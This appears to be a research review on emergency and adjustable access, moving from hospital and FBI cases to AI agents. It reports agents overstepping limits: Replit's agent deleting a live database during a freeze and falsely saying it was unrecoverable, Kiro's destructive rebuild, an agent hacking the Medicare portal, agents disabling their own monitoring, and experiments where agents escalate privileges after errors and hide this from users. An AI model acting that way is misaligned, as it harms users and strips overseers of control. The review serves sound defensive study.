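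In two of the trusts, staff had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, so access could be logged under the wrong person's name. In one trust, when an employee gave themselves access to a record, other staff could also open it for the next 24 hours. Ferreira and Lenzini identified this flaw in the break-the-glass model.

### One log entry, four explanations

One of the three heaviest users in the Portuguese log, whom Ferreira and colleagues call user B, invoked emergency override 131 times in four years. B selected the same reason every time, "I belong or should belong to the authorised group". At least four explanations fit those entries equally well.

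| Explanation | What may have happened | Evidence from outside the override log |
|---|---|---|
| Poor default permissions | B treats these patients, and the list is wrong | Appointments, referrals or test orders that connect B to the patients |
| Convenience | B could get the results another way, but the override is quicker | A check of whether an ordinary route was open to B |
| Ignorance | B misunderstands the rule or the warning | An interview, or a change in behaviour after an explanation |
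| Bad intent | B is curious about the patients or wants to exploit the information | A personal connection to the patients, and no part in their care |

Ferreira and colleagues asked whether such users were malicious, negligent or wrongly missing from the list, and concluded that only further investigation could settle it. More than one explanation may apply to the same person. The Australian figures include overrides on records that had no access controls. Strict defaults can't explain those overrides, so convenience and ignorance become more likely.

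Correcting poor defaults first makes sense because it removes many legitimate overrides from the log and leaves fewer entries to investigate. But if the hospital went too far and gave every doctor ordinary access to genetic reports, there would be almost no overrides, and a doctor who looked up a neighbour would no longer trigger a warning. Riksrevisjonen found that staff in the Norwegian trusts already had ordinary access to more than their work required. A low override rate can therefore mean either that the permissions fit the work or that they restrict very little.

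### Warning staff the same night

One hospital tested whether emailing staff a warning would reduce unauthorised access to patient records. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large academic medical center whom a monitoring system had flagged between January and July 2018. All had opened the record of a patient they were not treating, without permission. On the night of the access, the hospital emailed 219 of them to say that it had identified the access, knew of no work-related purpose for it, and considered unauthorised access a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

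Of the employees who received the email, 4 (2%) accessed patient records without authorisation again by the end of July, compared with 90 (40%) of those who weren't sent it. The hospital later verified that every flagged access was neither related to work nor authorised by the patient. It took no disciplinary action until the trial ended, so the difference came from the email rather than punishment.

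This is much stronger evidence than the Portuguese comparison because both groups worked in the same hospital at the same time. The paper calls the trial nonrandomized but also reports that the recipients were randomly selected, which leaves some doubt about how the hospital formed the groups. The trial took place at only one hospital, and Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The trial also covered unauthorised access in general, not emergency overrides. It could count only what the monitoring system caught, so an employee who responded to the warning by borrowing a colleague's login would have appeared to stop.

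The employees who weren't warned committed 326 further violations, 313 of them involving the same patient as the employee's first violation. This suggests an interest in a particular person more than general browsing. Poor defaults can't explain these accesses, since none of them were part of the employee's work. The trial doesn't show whether the cause was ignorance or bad intent, because the email both explained the rule and revealed that the hospital was watching, and either could have stopped someone.

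### Finding misuse in millions of entries

Warnings depend on finding the right accesses, and the University of Michigan Health System logged more than 4 million in one week. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) reduced the number that need attention by searching the hospital's other data for a reason for each access. Their program looks for a chain of facts that connects the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why Dave opened her record. If her appointment was with Dr Mike, a longer chain can still explain Dave's access when both doctors work in pediatrics.

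The program finds common kinds of chain automatically, and an administrator can review them before use. It also infers which staff work together, since hospitals often don't record that. It explained more than 94% of the roughly 4.5 million accesses in a Michigan log. That could still leave as many as 270,000 unexplained, far too many to investigate individually, and an unexplained access isn't necessarily misuse.

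An explained access isn't necessarily proper either. One of the paper's example explanations is that the employee had opened the same record before. That is reasonable for a doctor following a patient, but it would also have explained nearly all the repeat violations by unwarned staff in the email trial. Links between colleagues can similarly explain an access by someone who was just curious about one of the department's patients.

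Two studies applied other methods directly to overrides. Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018), in *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a university medical center into plausible and questionable ones, and had hospital staff and outside experts check the results. The hospital's data protection officer could then concentrate on the questionable accesses instead of random samples. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) used the break-the-glass log of the Academic Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital, to profile each user and compare the profile with those of similar users. Hospital experts found the resulting charts easy to understand. But a comparison with peers won't reveal a bad habit that a whole ward shares, and it may flag a specialist whose work is simply unusual.

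Rare misuse is hard to detect even with a good method. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 overrides is malicious, and a detector flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It would correctly flag 90 overrides and wrongly flag 1,998, so only about 4% of its alerts would be right. Investigators may still find the alerts useful, because they would have about 2,100 cases to check instead of 100,000, but the error rate is too high to justify automatically punishing everyone flagged.

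Researchers also rarely know which accesses in a real log were misuse, so they can't easily measure how much a detector misses. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists logs with too little context and a lack of validated measures among the gaps in early work. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* reports that testing on real audit logs is still rare.

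Patients in Denmark also help detect abuse. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* describes how the health service writes to citizens when a doctor with no recorded treatment relationship has opened their data. A patient may recognise the doctor's name as that of a neighbour or a relative's new partner, a connection no hospital database would show. Denmark also regularly checks random log samples. It detects only a few cases of abuse a year, but the number it misses is unknown.

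### Which findings apply to agents

All of these logs record human users, so applying them to AI agents requires inference. The findings about permissions and record-keeping transfer best because they don't depend on why someone used an override. If an agent needs elevation in a quarter of its tasks, its baseline probably doesn't fit its work, whatever model it runs on, and the owner should review it. The Australian problem of people using overrides when there was nothing to override is easy to avoid with an agent, because the system can withhold elevation until the ordinary route has failed.

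The gap between clinics' answers and the central log is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its actions. The system that enforces access should keep the log. As with borrowed passwords, an agent that uses its user's credentials appears in the log as the user, so an auditor can't tell which of them acted. Giving each agent its own identity solves this, provided the log also records whom the agent was working for.

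Typed reasons are even less useful from an agent than from hospital staff. When staff type only a full stop, a reviewer can see that nobody explained the access, but an agent may give a convincing reason that came from an attacker. Fabbri and LeFevre's method suits agents better because it looks for the reason in other records. An owner could require a chain of records linking the resource to the agent's current task, and count only records that the agent can't alter.

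Evidence about deterring people transfers poorly to AI agents. The email trial worked on people who could feel embarrassed or fear for their jobs, and who remembered the warning for months. An agent may start its next task with no memory of the last one. A notice can still affect an agent during a task, as it did in Santos-Grueiro's experiment, though the effect depended heavily on the model. The equivalent of a same-night email for an agent is revoking the privilege or correcting its standing instructions.

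The four explanations also change for an agent. Poor defaults remain, but unclear instructions replace ignorance. An agent may use an override because it is the quickest way to finish a task, rather than out of boredom or curiosity about a neighbour. Any bad intent may be that of whoever wrote the text the agent read. Unlike a hospital, the owner can investigate this by running the agent again in a test environment with the suspicious text removed. If the agent no longer asks for the override over several runs, the text was probably the cause.

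Comparison with peers could work better for agents than for staff, because copies of one agent doing the same job should behave more alike than a ward of nurses, so a single hijacked copy would stand out. It could work worse if the same malicious page hijacks all the copies, because none of them would look unusual beside the others. The owner therefore also needs to compare the agents' behaviour with how they behaved before they read the page.

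## Incidents in which emergency or adjustable access was abused

Inspectors, courts and journalists trace individual failures from the first request to the damage, providing details that an access log can lack even when it records thousands of staff overrides. They usually don't know how many similar requests went well. The best-documented cases come from police work and online fraud, where people have invented emergencies and faked low risk for years. The record for AI agents is shorter, and most of it concerns agents that had too much access before anything went wrong.

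### The FBI's exigent letters

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI arranged for a telephone company's fraud analyst to work in its New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. At first the analyst supplied call records in response to grand jury subpoenas. Later the FBI began sending letters that cited an emergency and promised a subpoena would follow. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told Congress how these "exigent letters" became routine.

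The FBI could lawfully get the records with a subpoena or a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval but does require written reasons, review by an FBI lawyer and a senior official's signature. The law also let telephone companies hand over records voluntarily in certain emergencies. The FBI used exigent letters instead of subpoenas or national security letters, and many of these requests didn't qualify for voluntary disclosure because there was no emergency.

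Between March 2003 and November 2006, an FBI headquarters unit that analysed telephone records sent at least 722 of these letters to three companies, asking about more than 2,000 numbers. Most of the letters stated that the FBI had already submitted subpoena requests to the US Attorney's Office, but in most cases it had not.

The letters worked like a break-glass override. The unit had no standing right to the records. It got them immediately by claiming an emergency, and the legal check was supposed to come afterwards. But FBI supervisors and lawyers did not review the letters, and the unit had no effective way to ensure that the promised subpoenas followed. Staff later told the inspector general that they thought someone else had approved the letters, that they had inherited the practice, that the companies accepted the letters, or that following up wasn't their responsibility.

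The companies could have refused, but from April 2003 some of their employees worked in the FBI unit's office, and FBI staff regarded them as part of the team. These employees sometimes drafted the letters for the FBI to sign, even though they were in the position of the guard in Saltzer and Schroeder's model of access control, who is supposed to check each request.

Before long, FBI staff often skipped the letters too. They requested records for at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by telephone and on sticky notes. In "sneak peeks", company employees summarised a person's call records or let FBI staff read them on screen. A senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". Overrides became a habit in Norwegian hospitals too, but the FBI's requests could also bring in more records than they should have. Many gave no date range, so the FBI collected records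 covering longer periods than a proper demand would have produced.

FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and didn't stop them. They later told the unit to revise the letters but approved their continued use. In 2006, after the inspector general had begun asking questions, the FBI issued the first of 11 blanket national security letters to cover records it already had. The law doesn't allow such letters to apply retroactively. The FBI didn't disclose in any of the 11 that it already held the records, in some cases for more than three years. The letters were meant to validate past access, so they couldn't replace a review that might have found the access improper.

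By then the FBI had loaded many of the records into databases that authorised staff across the government could search. In one investigation of a leak to the press, reporters' call records stayed in a database for over three years, until the inspector general's investigators found that the FBI had obtained them improperly. The FBI eventually deleted the records for nearly 20% of the telephone numbers listed in the exigent and blanket letters.

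Fine also acknowledged that the FBI was under pressure from hundreds of threats a year. Some letters helped it evaluate some of the most serious terrorist threats of the period. After the inspector general's first report in March 2007, the FBI stopped using the letters, trained its staff and moved the company employees out of its offices. It kept a procedure for real emergencies.

A limit on unreviewed overrides might have exposed the problem much sooner. The 722 letters average about 16 a month. At that pace, if the companies had refused new emergency requests whenever ten earlier ones still lacked a subpoena, and no subpoenas had arrived, the practice would have stalled in about three weeks. An agent's owner could set the same kind of limit, with the system blocking further overrides until a reviewer has dealt with the earlier ones. But a backlog could then block access in a real emergency,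 so it may be better to send the next request to a more senior person than to refuse it.

### Forged emergency requests

Real FBI employees signed the exigent letters, but criminals now make similar claims by sending emergency data requests from stolen police accounts. These requests let an investigator ask a technology company for a customer's details without a court order, by stating that someone will be hurt or killed unless the company responds quickly. According to Krebs on Security (2024), someone may die if the company delays, but complying may give a customer's records to a criminal.

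The volume of requests makes careful checking harder. The US telephone company Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, about 200 a day. It provided records for about 90% of all law enforcement demands, including ordinary demands with court documents, so that figure doesn't show how often emergency requests succeeded.

The US Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft* describes ViLE, a group that collected people's personal details and demanded money to keep them off a public website. Two members used a police officer's stolen password to enter a federal law enforcement portal, and investigators said they had also faked life-threatening situations to obtain personal information. When prosecutors charged the men, the department said one had also entered a foreign officer's email account and used it to send supposed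 emergency requests to social media companies. In 2025 the two received prison sentences of 27 and 25 months.

The foreign officer's stolen email account made the emergency claim believable, though it gave the thief no right to see any customer's data. A company can quickly check a sender's address, but the address shows only which account sent the request, not who was using it. An emergency request also comes without a court document to verify, so the company has to judge the claim mostly by how convincing it is.

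A forger can easily add convincing details to an emergency data request. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned of an increase in forum posts by criminals offering forged requests. It describes one sent to PayPal that cited a child trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. PayPal refused it. The FBI advises companies to check whether the laws cited fit the country the request comes from and, if they have doubts, to contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. Contacting only the sender could fail, because a reply to a hacked account reaches the hacker. The company needs a telephone number that it has found independently.

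Kodex, a company founded by a former FBI agent, screens police requests for about 60 technology companies. It told Krebs on Security that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in 12 months and that 485 of them, about 30%, had failed a second check. Few other figures on emergency claims include the total number of requests. The 30% isn't a fraud rate, since a real officer may fail the check because of a mistake, a good forgery may pass, and requests that go through Kodex may differ from those that don't.

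Suppose all 485 were improper and the other 1,112 were proper. Granting every request immediately would then be worthwhile, by the comparison based on Povey's reasoning, if a wrongful disclosure did less than about 2.3 times as much harm as refusing a proper request. If a proper request may save a life, a company can easily conclude that it should comply, and the criminals rely on this. But the company can also delay its answer while it makes a second check, which is worthwhile if delaying proper requests does less harm than the disclosures it prevents.

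Kodex also rates the people who send requests, giving higher ratings to officials with a long history of valid requests. These ratings help against newly created accounts, but a thief who takes over an established officer's account may inherit the officer's good record. Matt Donahue, Kodex's founder, describes a hypothetical scheme that also exploits trust. An impostor first asks a company to freeze a customer's account, which reveals no information, and returns days or weeks later to ask for the money in it. An access system that gave an agent more privileges after a run of harmless requests would have the same weakness.

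Criminals have also targeted the portals that companies use to screen requests. According to TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal*, Google confirmed in September 2025 that criminals had created a fraudulent account in its portal for police requests, though they accessed no user data. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, found a criminal advertising US police email accounts for $1,000 each and access to Kodex's portal for $2,000. The advertisement suggests that criminals see portal access as worth paying for, though it doesn't prove that the seller could deliver.

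### Imitating a low-risk user

Criminals can exaggerate the need for access by forging an emergency, but they can also make a request look less risky than it is. Many large websites use risk-based authentication, which compares each login with the user's earlier ones. *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems* (2023) explains that the website calculates a risk score from features such as the device, the browser and the time of the login. If someone logs in from their usual device and location, the website grants access without further checks. If the device and location are unusual, it may ask for further proof, such as confirmation of an email address.

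A step-up check based on a risk score stops many thieves who have only a password, but it depends on thieves being unable to imitate the usual devices and behaviour of large numbers of victims. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) describes a Russian criminal market that made this possible. Malicious software on victims' computers collected their passwords and details of their devices and browsers. The market sold this information as a profile, together with software that made the buyer's login look like the victim's.

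About 262,000 profiles were on sale when Campobasso and Allodi collected their data. Prices ranged from $0.70 to $96, and half of the profiles cost $5 or less. Access to money raised the price most. In their statistical model, a profile that included a cryptocurrency account cost about $10 more than a similar profile without one, and a profile with a banking or payment account cost about $6 more. About 12% of the profiles had no browser data and so couldn't be used for this kind of impersonation. Few of the others contained a complete copy of the victim's browser characteristics, although the market's software could construct a substitute from other stolen data.

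Campobasso and Allodi bought no profiles, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't measure how often the imitation worked. They had only indirect evidence that it did: the market was growing, its operators kept profiles up to date, and prices had roughly doubled since November 2019. They also cite earlier research that found attacks using profile information from fake login pages were 40 times more likely to succeed than attacks using leaked passwords. Some of that difference may be because a password stolen directly from its owner is more likely to be current than one from an old leak.

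*Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) later measured the same market's sales, which are better evidence of demand than asking prices. It also cites a study that tested similar evasion techniques and found login services vulnerable to them. But sales don't show how many purchased profiles let the buyer into an account.

The website rated a login as less risky if it resembled the user's previous logins. This score could be accurate for most users and still fail against someone who had copied the features it measured. Stolen data could also defeat the extra check. The average profile in Campobasso and Allodi's sample included more than 30 sets of stolen data from online services and other sources. If one of these gave access to the victim's email, the thief could read any code that the website sent there.

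When an attacker hijacks an agent through prompt injection, the agent keeps running on its usual computer, in its usual location and with its own valid token, so a risk score based on those features would remain low. The agent's behaviour may change, but the attacker could limit requests to actions the agent often performs. The owner therefore needs signals that don't depend on whether the agent looks familiar, such as elastic least privilege's record of whether a session has handled untrusted input.

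### Agents that already had the access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when no one may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. By Lemkin's account, posted online at the time, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it.

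The freeze was meant to limit what the agent could do, but it was only an instruction. The agent could still write to the live database, and no program checked whether a freeze was in force before a write went through. As in Santos-Grueiro's experiment, telling a model that it no longer had permission didn't guarantee that it would stop.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code. Separate databases would protect live data even if the agent ignored an instruction. The recovery shows the value of Povey's recoverability condition, although the agent's false statement could have led a less persistent user to give up.

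The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked". This isn't good evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action without access to the real cause. The commands the agent ran and the permissions it held are better evidence.

An incident at Amazon led to a public disagreement about whether an AI agent or its permissions were to blame. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro change a system in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which led to a 13-hour interruption of a service that lets customers examine their cloud spending. Employees quoted by the newspaper said that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that the change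 went ahead without the normally required approval from a second person.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that the interruption affected one service in one of its regions. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

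The two accounts are largely compatible. The agent chose a destructive repair, and its permissions allowed it. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the settings, while the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Neither account shows whether an engineer working without the agent would have deleted the environment. Even in Amazon's version, the agent had access it shouldn't have had, and excess access is the problem an owner can most reliably correct. A ceiling on deletion, like the one in AWS DevOps Agent, would address this kind of failure whichever explanation is right.

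The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 raises a different problem, because the agent didn't belong to the organisation it harmed. An OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance, and accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) also reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

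These accounts describe a break-in, not a temporary grant that lasted too long or covered too much. The Australian government could protect the portal but could not control the agent's privileges. OpenAI could control which outside systems the agent could reach. As in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, network access let an agent act where nobody had authorised it to. An owner who limits which tools an agent may use, but not where those tools can connect, may be granting far more access than intended.

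The Australian government didn't learn of the June breach until September. Hollingworth reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that indicate delays on the Australian side as well. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the same publication's November article, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

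Most designs for reviewing an agent's actions assume that the agent's owner also owns the systems at risk. Here, OpenAI ran the agent, but the Australian government needed to respond. Even a complete log at OpenAI would have helped Australia only after OpenAI shared what it showed. An owner whose agents can reach outside systems therefore needs a procedure for telling other organisations by a deadline, as well as one for internal review.

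### Which failures involved a change of access

The cases differ in whether someone gained access while the work was under way or simply used access that was already there.

| Case | Change in access at runtime |
|---|---|
| FBI exigent letters | Yes. A claim of emergency opened records that the FBI unit had no standing right to see. |
| Forged emergency data requests | Yes, when they succeeded. A false claim led a company to disclose data it would otherwise have withheld. |
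| Imitated low-risk users | Partly. A low risk score removed an extra check, but the victim's account kept its usual privileges. |
| Replit | No. The agent had excessive standing access, and the code freeze didn't reduce it. |
| Kiro | None reported. By Amazon's account, the standing permissions were too broad. |
| Medicare portal | No grant reported. The agent broke into a system from outside. |

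OpenAI's agents also weakened internal safety monitoring during their tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This changed the oversight of the agents more than their access to data or tools. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

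The clearest abuses of temporary access thus involve people, while the agent cases mainly support giving agents less access to begin with. Few agents have had temporary access for long, so these cases don't show that it is safer to give to agents than to people. Until August 2026, for example, AWS DevOps Agent could read customers' systems but not change them.

The human cases are still relevant because people exploited the information used to decide whether to widen access. The FBI's letters cited emergencies that often didn't exist, the forged requests relied on a stolen identity, and the criminal market copied the features that a risk score measured. An attacker could use all of these methods against a system that adjusts an agent's access. Fixed access avoids them only because no decision is made at runtime, and the Replit and Kiro cases show what can happen when that access is too broad.

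### What incident reports cannot establish

None of these reports gives the rate at which emergency or adjustable access fails, which would require both the number of failures and the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. In the FBI case, even the number of failures is incomplete. Fine found that the FBI sent at least 722 exigent letters and made informal requests about at least 3,500 phone numbers, but its records were too poor to establish the full extent. The Kodex figures include a total, but they count failed checks, not confirmed frauds.

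A growing number of reports doesn't necessarily mean agents are becoming less reliable. If companies gave agents ten times as many tasks and the failure rate fell by half, there would still be five times as many failures. Reports may also increase because journalists are paying more attention, or because companies have started to disclose incidents they once kept private.

The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. The exigent letters came to light through an inspector general who could question staff and examine internal documents. Lemkin happened to be posting about his project online when the database disappeared, and people who knew about the Kiro case told a newspaper. Published incidents probably underrepresent quiet disclosures compared with visible damage, because an owner is likely to notice a deleted database or a long interruption but may never notice that an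 agent copied private files without disrupting anything.

Harm from refusing access is even less likely to be recorded. A forged emergency request that succeeds can lead to a criminal case, whereas an officer who receives data too late may never know whether an earlier answer would have helped. If an agent lacks permission to stop a data leak, the incident report may describe the leak but omit the missing permission. Someone who reads only about abused access could therefore conclude that tighter limits are always safer, even though Povey's comparison also depends on the harm from refusal.

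Incident reports are more useful for identifying a possible cause than for estimating how much a remedy would help. Separating live databases from test ones would probably have prevented the Replit deletion, because the agent could not have reached the live data. A second approver at Amazon might have refused the change or might have approved it without noticing that it deleted the environment, so it is harder to say how much damage this remedy would have prevented. The benefit of approval prompts in general is also hard to estimate, because people who see too many may stop reading them carefully.

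An owner's records can provide the denominator for a failure rate, but a record with no failures doesn't show that the rate is zero. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, the owner can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. This assumes that the tasks are independent, that later tasks resemble them, and that the owner would have noticed every failure. With the same record, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still fail almost 30 times a day.

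## Experiments on agents with limited or spare access

In a simulation, researchers can give an agent access to a powerful tool, make the ordinary tool fail or plant an attack, and then repeat the task with one thing changed. No one can rerun a real incident this way, such as when Replit's agent deleted a live database, to see what the agent would have done with narrower permissions.

### When a more powerful tool is within reach

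Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents use more privilege than a task needs. Each of their 544 scenarios gives an agent a routine task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are standard tools with narrow permissions. The other three have broader access, make wider or longer-lasting changes, or skip a safeguard. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent can go through the adviser's form, the registrar or the course software. It can also force the entry as an administrator, write directly to the enrolment database or edit a file on the server.

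Each standard tool returns a temporary error on the first call and succeeds on the second. The powerful tools always work the first time. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns, before trying every standard tool.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors set off much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but used one after trying one standard tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. In the enrolment scenario, the small model Qwen3-4B received an error message with a request to retry, but forced the entry as an administrator instead.

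Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all the scenarios on eight models. Most rates were similar to the earlier ones, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 55.9% to 12.9%. The two teams used different model settings and tool orders, so a published rate may not hold for another owner's setup.

The rerun also showed that the original measure misses much of the problem. It doesn't count an agent that tries each standard tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a second call to any standard tool would have worked. The table gives some of the rerun's results, as percentages of scenarios.

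| Model | Powerful tool before trying every standard one | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed with standard tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 70.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 |

Kimi looks fairly careful in the first column but careless in the second. Claude rarely used a powerful tool, but it also completed only a fifth of its tasks with any tool, because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. An owner who wants an agent to ask for help when stuck might be satisfied with many of those runs.

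### Showing agents what their tools can do

Elastic least privilege shows an agent the cost of each privilege, but Parkinson and two colleagues, who proposed it, left open whether models would use those costs when planning. All three were on the team for the rerun, which tested part of this question by adding a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". No program enforced the costs, so the agent could ignore them.

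The notes made agents less likely to use a powerful tool before trying every standard one. The rate fell by 3 to 19 percentage points on seven of the eight models, while Claude had almost no room to improve. A note in the same format about response times produced no such drop, so the information about privilege caused the effect. The notes still worked on two small models when 30% of the costs were random.

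With most models, though, the notes mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. With DeepSeek-v3.2, early use fell from 18.6% to 5.7% of scenarios, but use at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. Adding an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry at the same level first helped more. With both the notes and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of its tasks using only standard tools, up from 18.8%.

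In one scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without help tried one standard tool and then switched to a powerful one. With the notes, it tried all three standard tools before using the same powerful one. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, and the call worked. The instruction recommends retrying, which always succeeds in these scenarios, so it would probably help less with a tool that stays broken.

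Training can also reduce over-privileged choices, but ordinary safety training may not. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. The training greatly reduced harmful actions, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. They then trained models specifically to prefer standard tools, rewarding them for completing a task with those tools and penalising them for using a powerful tool too early. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests.

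The training tasks followed the same pattern of one failure and then success. The model may therefore have learned partly that retrying works, not only that it should avoid unnecessary privilege. None of the tasks required a powerful tool, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model would still use one when it should.

### When an ordinary error leads an agent too far

Agents can also overreach without being offered a special tool. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks on a computer or the web and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that doesn't exist, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error, about 65%, the agent did at least one thing that the researchers rated as a medium or severe problem, such as searching through unrelated files, contacting strangers or getting around access controls.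 In half of those runs, the agent didn't tell the user.

One of the errors tested spare access directly. A user asked for a summary of a file that the agent's account had no permission to read, on a computer where the agent could run commands as an administrator without a password. Jha and colleagues counted 22 cases of privilege escalation in 72 runs with GPT-5. Fourteen came from the 18 runs in Magentic-One, one of four software frameworks that ran the model. Two other frameworks had one case each. The framework therefore made a large difference, and an owner can't judge from the model alone how likely an agent is to escalate its privileges.

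In another test, the user asked for a protected file, and the agents escalated in 44 cases across 72 runs. That number is harder to interpret, since someone who asks for a protected file may expect the agent to use administrator rights. Across the two tests, Jha and colleagues also counted 13 cases in which the agent changed the access controls, which could leave a file exposed after the task ended.

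In a trial run before the main study, Jha and colleagues asked an agent running GPT-5.2 to open a nonexistent text file on a researcher's website. Without breaking into anything, the agent guessed other addresses on the site, searched web archives, found the researcher's GitHub account, and downloaded and read every text file there. One file contained AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

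Every run behind the 65% figure contained an error, and the researchers chose which errors to include, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents fail in normal use. A language model classified the runs, using categories and severity guidelines that people had reviewed. For three of the five frameworks, the researchers allowed full use of the files and command line, which they argue is how many people run such agents.

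If narrowing an agent's access blocks something it needs, the agent gets the same kind of "permission denied" error that preceded many of these escalations. It may then use another privilege that the owner forgot about, such as the administrator command. A narrower scope is safer only if it restricts every route to the same resource.

### Predicting the permissions a task needs

Noyan's evaluation of task-based permission scoping shows how often a tight scope would cause such errors. In its three-layer design, the agent's department determines its maximum permissions, a classifier narrows them to fit the task, and a list of prohibitions blocks combinations that company policy forbids. Of the 600 written tasks, 500 were used to train the classifier and 100 to test it.

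The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, small enough to run on the company's own computers. It estimated the probability that a task needed each permission, and the system required a higher probability before granting a riskier one. At the recommended setting, the threshold was 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, such as reading a database, and 0.4 for the safest.

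Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system must withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and achieve a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that a task needed, averaged over the types of permission. At the recommended setting, the classifier's precision was 0.915, but it withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 30%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission in as few as 10% of tasks, but its precision at that setting was 0.697. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings Noyan tried.

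These missing permissions were spread across 12 of the 15 types, so no simple exception would fix most of them. Unnecessary grants were more concentrated. A quarter of them were for reading a database, so an owner could reduce the risk by requiring separate approval for that permission.

The third layer added no measurable benefit when the classifier was working. Without the classifier, the prohibitions reduced the risk-weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Many such tasks need two permissions that can be dangerous together, such as reading private data and sending a message. Noyan concludes that the system should check these combinations while the agent works, using more finely divided permissions.

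The experiment measured how much access an agent would hold, but no agent carried out the tasks. The 84.4% reduction in risk-weighted access doesn't mean that 84.4% of attacks would fail, because an attack that needs only the remaining permissions would still work. The classifier also relies on the task description being accurate, so an attacker who could alter the description could get extra permissions for the agent.

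### How RATION monitors a task

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets limits before a task begins and keeps count while it runs. The team, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, set out to apply the older idea of a risk budget to agents.

RATION first learns what normal work looks like. A language model sorts past requests into categories, such as making payments or managing files. For each category, RATION lists every tool that agents used in past runs. It also limits the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone outside, and the amount of text the model processes. Each limit is the 95th percentile of past runs.

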